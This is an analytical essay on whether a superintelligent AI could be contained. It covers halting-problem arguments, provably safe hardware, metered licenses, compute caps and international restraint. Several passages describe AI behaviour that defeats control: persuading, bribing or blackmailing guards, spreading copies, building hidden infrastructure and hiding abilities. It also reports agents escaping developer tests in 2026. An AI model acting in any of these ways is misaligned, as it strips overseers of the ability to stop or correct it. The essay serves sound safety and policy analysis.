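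The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputes the more basic assumption that great intelligence brings great power. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), his review of Bostrom's book, he asks whether a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants have far larger brains than mice but don't control them. He also argues that running faster only saves time, because a machine that is ten times slower can still do everything the faster one can, in ten times as long.

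MIRI replied in February 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. An AI wouldn't need to be all-powerful to defeat people, the reply argues, just as people dominate chimpanzees without being all-powerful. It also treats saved time as a huge advantage. Transistors switch more than a million times as fast as neurons fire, and an AI that thought a million times as fast as a person would do

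1,000,000 hours ÷ 8,766 hours per year ≈ 114 years

of thinking in an hour. MIRI concedes that the advantage shrinks if the AI has to wait for the physical world. If a discovery needs a new particle accelerator, building the accelerator may take longer than the thinking, and people would have an easier time monitoring the AI.

MIRI has the stronger argument on whether speed matters, but its millionfold figure describes what physics might allow. The leading models of 2026 write around ten times as fast as Aguirre's estimate of human thought. A speed limit could remove that advantage and prevent the much larger one that MIRI worries about, but it wouldn't help against an AI that had better ideas than humans.

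Even a brilliant thinker needs data. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea to the finished theory of general relativity, and he tested his equations against the measured orbit of Mercury. A faster mind could have shortened the eight years, but it would still have needed the measurements. This is a reason to keep an AI away from laboratories, but a weaker reason to expect a model to know little if it has already trained on much of what people have written.

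Davis also thinks an off switch is easy to build. Engineers could put a device inside a robot, out of its reach, that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. That seems right for one robot, as long as somebody sends the signal in time, but the device would not stop copies of the AI on other machines. His advice on infrastructure is stronger. He would let only conventional, well-understood programs control the power grid and nuclear weapons, which would stop an AI from gaining control of its own electricity through its ordinary work.

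### The argument from the halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They build on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. The basic idea is that if such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a program that ran the predictor on its own code and then did the opposite of the prediction.

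Their proof turns a perfect safety checker into a perfect halting predictor.

1. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless, isolated program whose halting is in question, and call it T.
3. Write a new program that runs T and, if T finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so the checker's verdict on it reveals whether T stops.
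5. No program can reveal that for every T, so the perfect checker can't exist.

They then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, with the state of the world as its input. Checking the superintelligence would therefore mean checking every program.

The proof is correct, but it covers much less than the paper's title suggests. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied within weeks in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The theorem rules out a method that works on every possible program, while engineers need to check particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. CSER adds that developers could build a highly capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, because the problems people care about aren't arbitrary.

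Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but doubt that such programs could solve the world's hardest problems. Their doubt repeats Bostrom's dilemma and rests on a judgment about usefulness that the theorem doesn't support. They also concede that approximate checkers are possible, with an error rate that could be arbitrarily small but never zero.

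The 2016 preprint *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues) used the example of "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. At the time, the record holder with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody knew whether about 40 other programs of that size would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof. The six-state case remains open. People can therefore settle hard cases one at a time, but settling even very small programs can take decades.

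Another reply is that Turing's theorem applies to machines with unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so a larger computer could in principle simulate it until it stopped or returned to an earlier state. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept this but consider it useless in practice. One megabit of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits. Testing every prompt is equally impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

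Melo and colleagues would instead restrict the AI's design. Developers would assemble an AI from parts with proven properties and force it to halt after a fixed number of steps. A separate program, the judge, would check each output and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, but somebody has to write a judge that can detect harm. The guarantee also weakens when the model works as an agent in a loop, because the judge may approve each of a hundred messages and miss their combined effect. Melo and colleagues therefore want the whole loop to have a fixed end as well.

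If a metered license stops a chip when its allowance runs out, every program on the chip stops by then, and nobody has to solve the halting problem. A program could still do harm before the deadline, but cutting the power doesn't require predicting whether it will. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a system when it would cause harm and letting it run otherwise. Their theorem shows only that this kind of sorting is impossible, so it doesn't apply to a breaker that stops harmless and harmful programs alike.

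A later paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, uses Turing's theorem and Gödel's work to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. That may well be true, but staff don't need to predict a machine's behavior to switch it off.

### Hardware that demands a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that, if nobody can check every program, machines should run only programs that come with a proof of safety. It presents this four-step approach as the only path to a controllable AGI.

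1. People write a specification, an exact statement of what a program must never do.
2. An AI writes the program, along with a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A chip checks each step of the proof with a small, fixed checking program.
4. The chip runs the program only if the proof is valid.

The AI in the second step doesn't have to be trustworthy. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard, and one existing checker takes only 300 lines of code. A superintelligence might find proofs that nobody else could, but it couldn't make a correct checker accept a false one. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same rule for DNA synthesizers, drones and chip factories. They expect AIs to persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard such things, so they prefer controls that guards can't override.

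They argue that nothing less than proof is enough. A computer has only finitely many states, they reason, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may well find it.

A way around a limit can exist without a superintelligence being likely to find it. For example, nobody can prove that an outsider will never get into a computer protected by a random 256-bit key, because the outsider could guess the key. But there are about 10^77 possible keys. Even if each of the world's 20 million AI chips tried 10^15 keys a second, they would need about 10^47 years to try them all. The key is safe in practice unless there is a shortcut to finding it. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists for the cryptography people use, including the signatures that a chip would check on a license.

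The work needed to verify software has become a smaller obstacle since 2023. Experts spent roughly 20 person-years verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of code. AI systems are now very good at proving theorems, as Tegmark and Omohundro predicted, so such proofs should take much less work.

Neural networks are a bigger problem. Tegmark and Omohundro expect them to be too messy to verify, so they want AIs to turn what the networks have learned into ordinary code. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of a widely used software-testing tool, argues that such code probably won't match neural networks at what they do best. If it can't, hardware that runs only proven programs would be safe, but it couldn't run the most capable AI systems.

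The main objection is that a proof covers a model of the world, and the world may differ from the model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) notes that verification works on fully specified systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no such complete set of rules. His best example is the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in its software but had no proof that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. If perfect verification removed that 20%, around 40% of missions would still fail.

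Computer hardware can also behave differently from its model. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that let ordinary processors leak secrets through small differences in timing. A proof about a program usually assumes that the processor works as its manual describes, so it wouldn't have revealed either flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge the general problem and list bounding the errors in models of physical hardware as an open challenge.

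DNA shows how quickly a specification can get out of hand. To prove that a new sequence could never harm anyone, Dickson argues, researchers would have to simulate a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of its life. A body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating one for a year would take

36 × 10^12 × 26,280 ≈ 10^18

times as much work, even if human cells were that simple. A commenter on Dickson's article objects that nobody proposed this. A synthesizer could carry a proof that it will never make certain listed pathogens, which is a much narrower claim. That is fair, but it leaves out every pathogen that isn't on the list.

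Software has the same difficulty. Another commenter on Dickson's article thinks engineers could prove that their own program resists attack, but that proving it will never damage another computer on the internet would take a complete description of all those computers, including flaws nobody has found. Omohundro replies that he mainly wants to protect infrastructure, and that verified hardware would allow hard limits on an AI's compute use and self-copying.

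This narrower use looks like the most promising part of the proposal, because "the counter never goes up without a valid signature" is a short, exact statement about a small circuit. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a version of the metered license, an idea they credit to Aguirre. A proof could show that the logic has no way to bypass the meter, but not that the officials who issue the licenses will resist persuasion or that no unverified chips exist elsewhere. When a commenter suggested that an AI might build its own hidden infrastructure, Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem and that the years before everything ran on proven hardware would be the most dangerous.

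### Preventing a superintelligence and holding one

These arguments all concern a superintelligence that is already running. A compute cap set early enough only has to stop people from building one, which is easier. The people who might try to evade the cap are companies, governments and criminals, and there is long experience of catching them. The arguments about unknown physics and superhuman persuasion then don't apply, unless an existing AI is already good enough to help people evade the cap.

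Limits on training also tolerate more mistakes than a box around a finished superintelligence, which might allow only one. If a hidden site with 1,000 H100s started a forbidden training run, it would need decades to reach Aguirre's compute cap, which would give inspectors many chances to find it.

Aguirre sees no meaningful way to control a system that people can neither understand nor predict, so he proposes caps to stop anyone from building one and wants more limited tools developed instead. Davis, who doubts most of Bostrom's argument, has no objection to rules that would halt AI research far short of human intelligence. He wrote in 2014 that such rules wouldn't affect any research for the foreseeable future, but that is no longer true.

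Prevention also relies on weak assumptions. Nobody knows how much compute is safe, and that amount keeps falling as software improves. Governments would also have to agree on a limit, and many people assume they can't because each would gain by racing ahead whatever the others did.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, disputes that assumption with an example. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose also that you value extinction at 0 and a world led by your country at 1. If the rival rushes, rushing is better for you too, because the risk is lower if you win. But if the rival waits, rushing is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth 0.9 times the value of a shared world, so waiting is better if you value a shared world at more than about 0.56.

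On these numbers, neither side wants to rush if it trusts the other to wait. Inspections and chip tracking could create that trust. The numbers are illustrative, and a government that put the risk of extinction at 1% would reach a different answer. Carlsmith thinks governments have real leverage because leading AI depends on a very specific chip supply chain. He also warns that international restraint could concentrate power dangerously or let authoritarian governments gain ground.

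Trying to prevent a superintelligence can make it harder to contain one later. During a long pause, chips may accumulate and algorithms may improve, so if the pause collapses, AI could advance very quickly before anyone has built good containment. Governments that rely on prevention would still be wise to install breakers and network controls.

### How the cases differ

How well a limit would hold depends on how capable the system is, how many copies of it exist, and whether people set the limit before the trouble started. The ratings in this table are based on judgment rather than measurement.

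| System | When the limits start | One copy in a known place | Copies in many places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near human level | Before it runs | Likely to hold | Likely to hold if the caps count all copies together |
| Near human level | After something goes wrong | Good chance of stopping it | Large sites stop; some small servers probably keep running |
| Far above human level | Before it runs | Uncertain, even with strict isolation | Poor |
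| Far above human level | After something goes wrong | Poor | Close to none with today's tools |

A system near human level makes mistakes that people can recognize. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in 2026 escaped because isolation was weak or missing, and staff could stop the tests once they understood what was happening. An air gap, a slow clock and a tested breaker would each have made the agents' work much harder. A system near human level might still beat a careless operator, particularly if it is better at hacking than at most other things.

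For a system far above human level, the number of people and machines involved probably matters most. One isolated copy that produces only checkable proofs has few people to persuade and little equipment to misuse. Thousands of copies serving customers have contact with millions of people, and each server is another place where somebody might have made a mistake. Limiting the speed of each copy wouldn't reduce the number of people or servers.

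The timing of these limits matters more as AI systems become more capable. Staff can install a circuit breaker while a system is still too weak to object or to understand what the breaker is for. If they wait until the system is far more capable than they are, it may already have copies elsewhere, allies among its users, or a role in running something too important to switch off.

Developers may also not know which row of the table describes their system. A system can be near human level at conversation and far above it at finding software flaws, and it can hide some of its abilities. It would be safer to choose limits for the highest level of capability that the evidence doesn't rule out.
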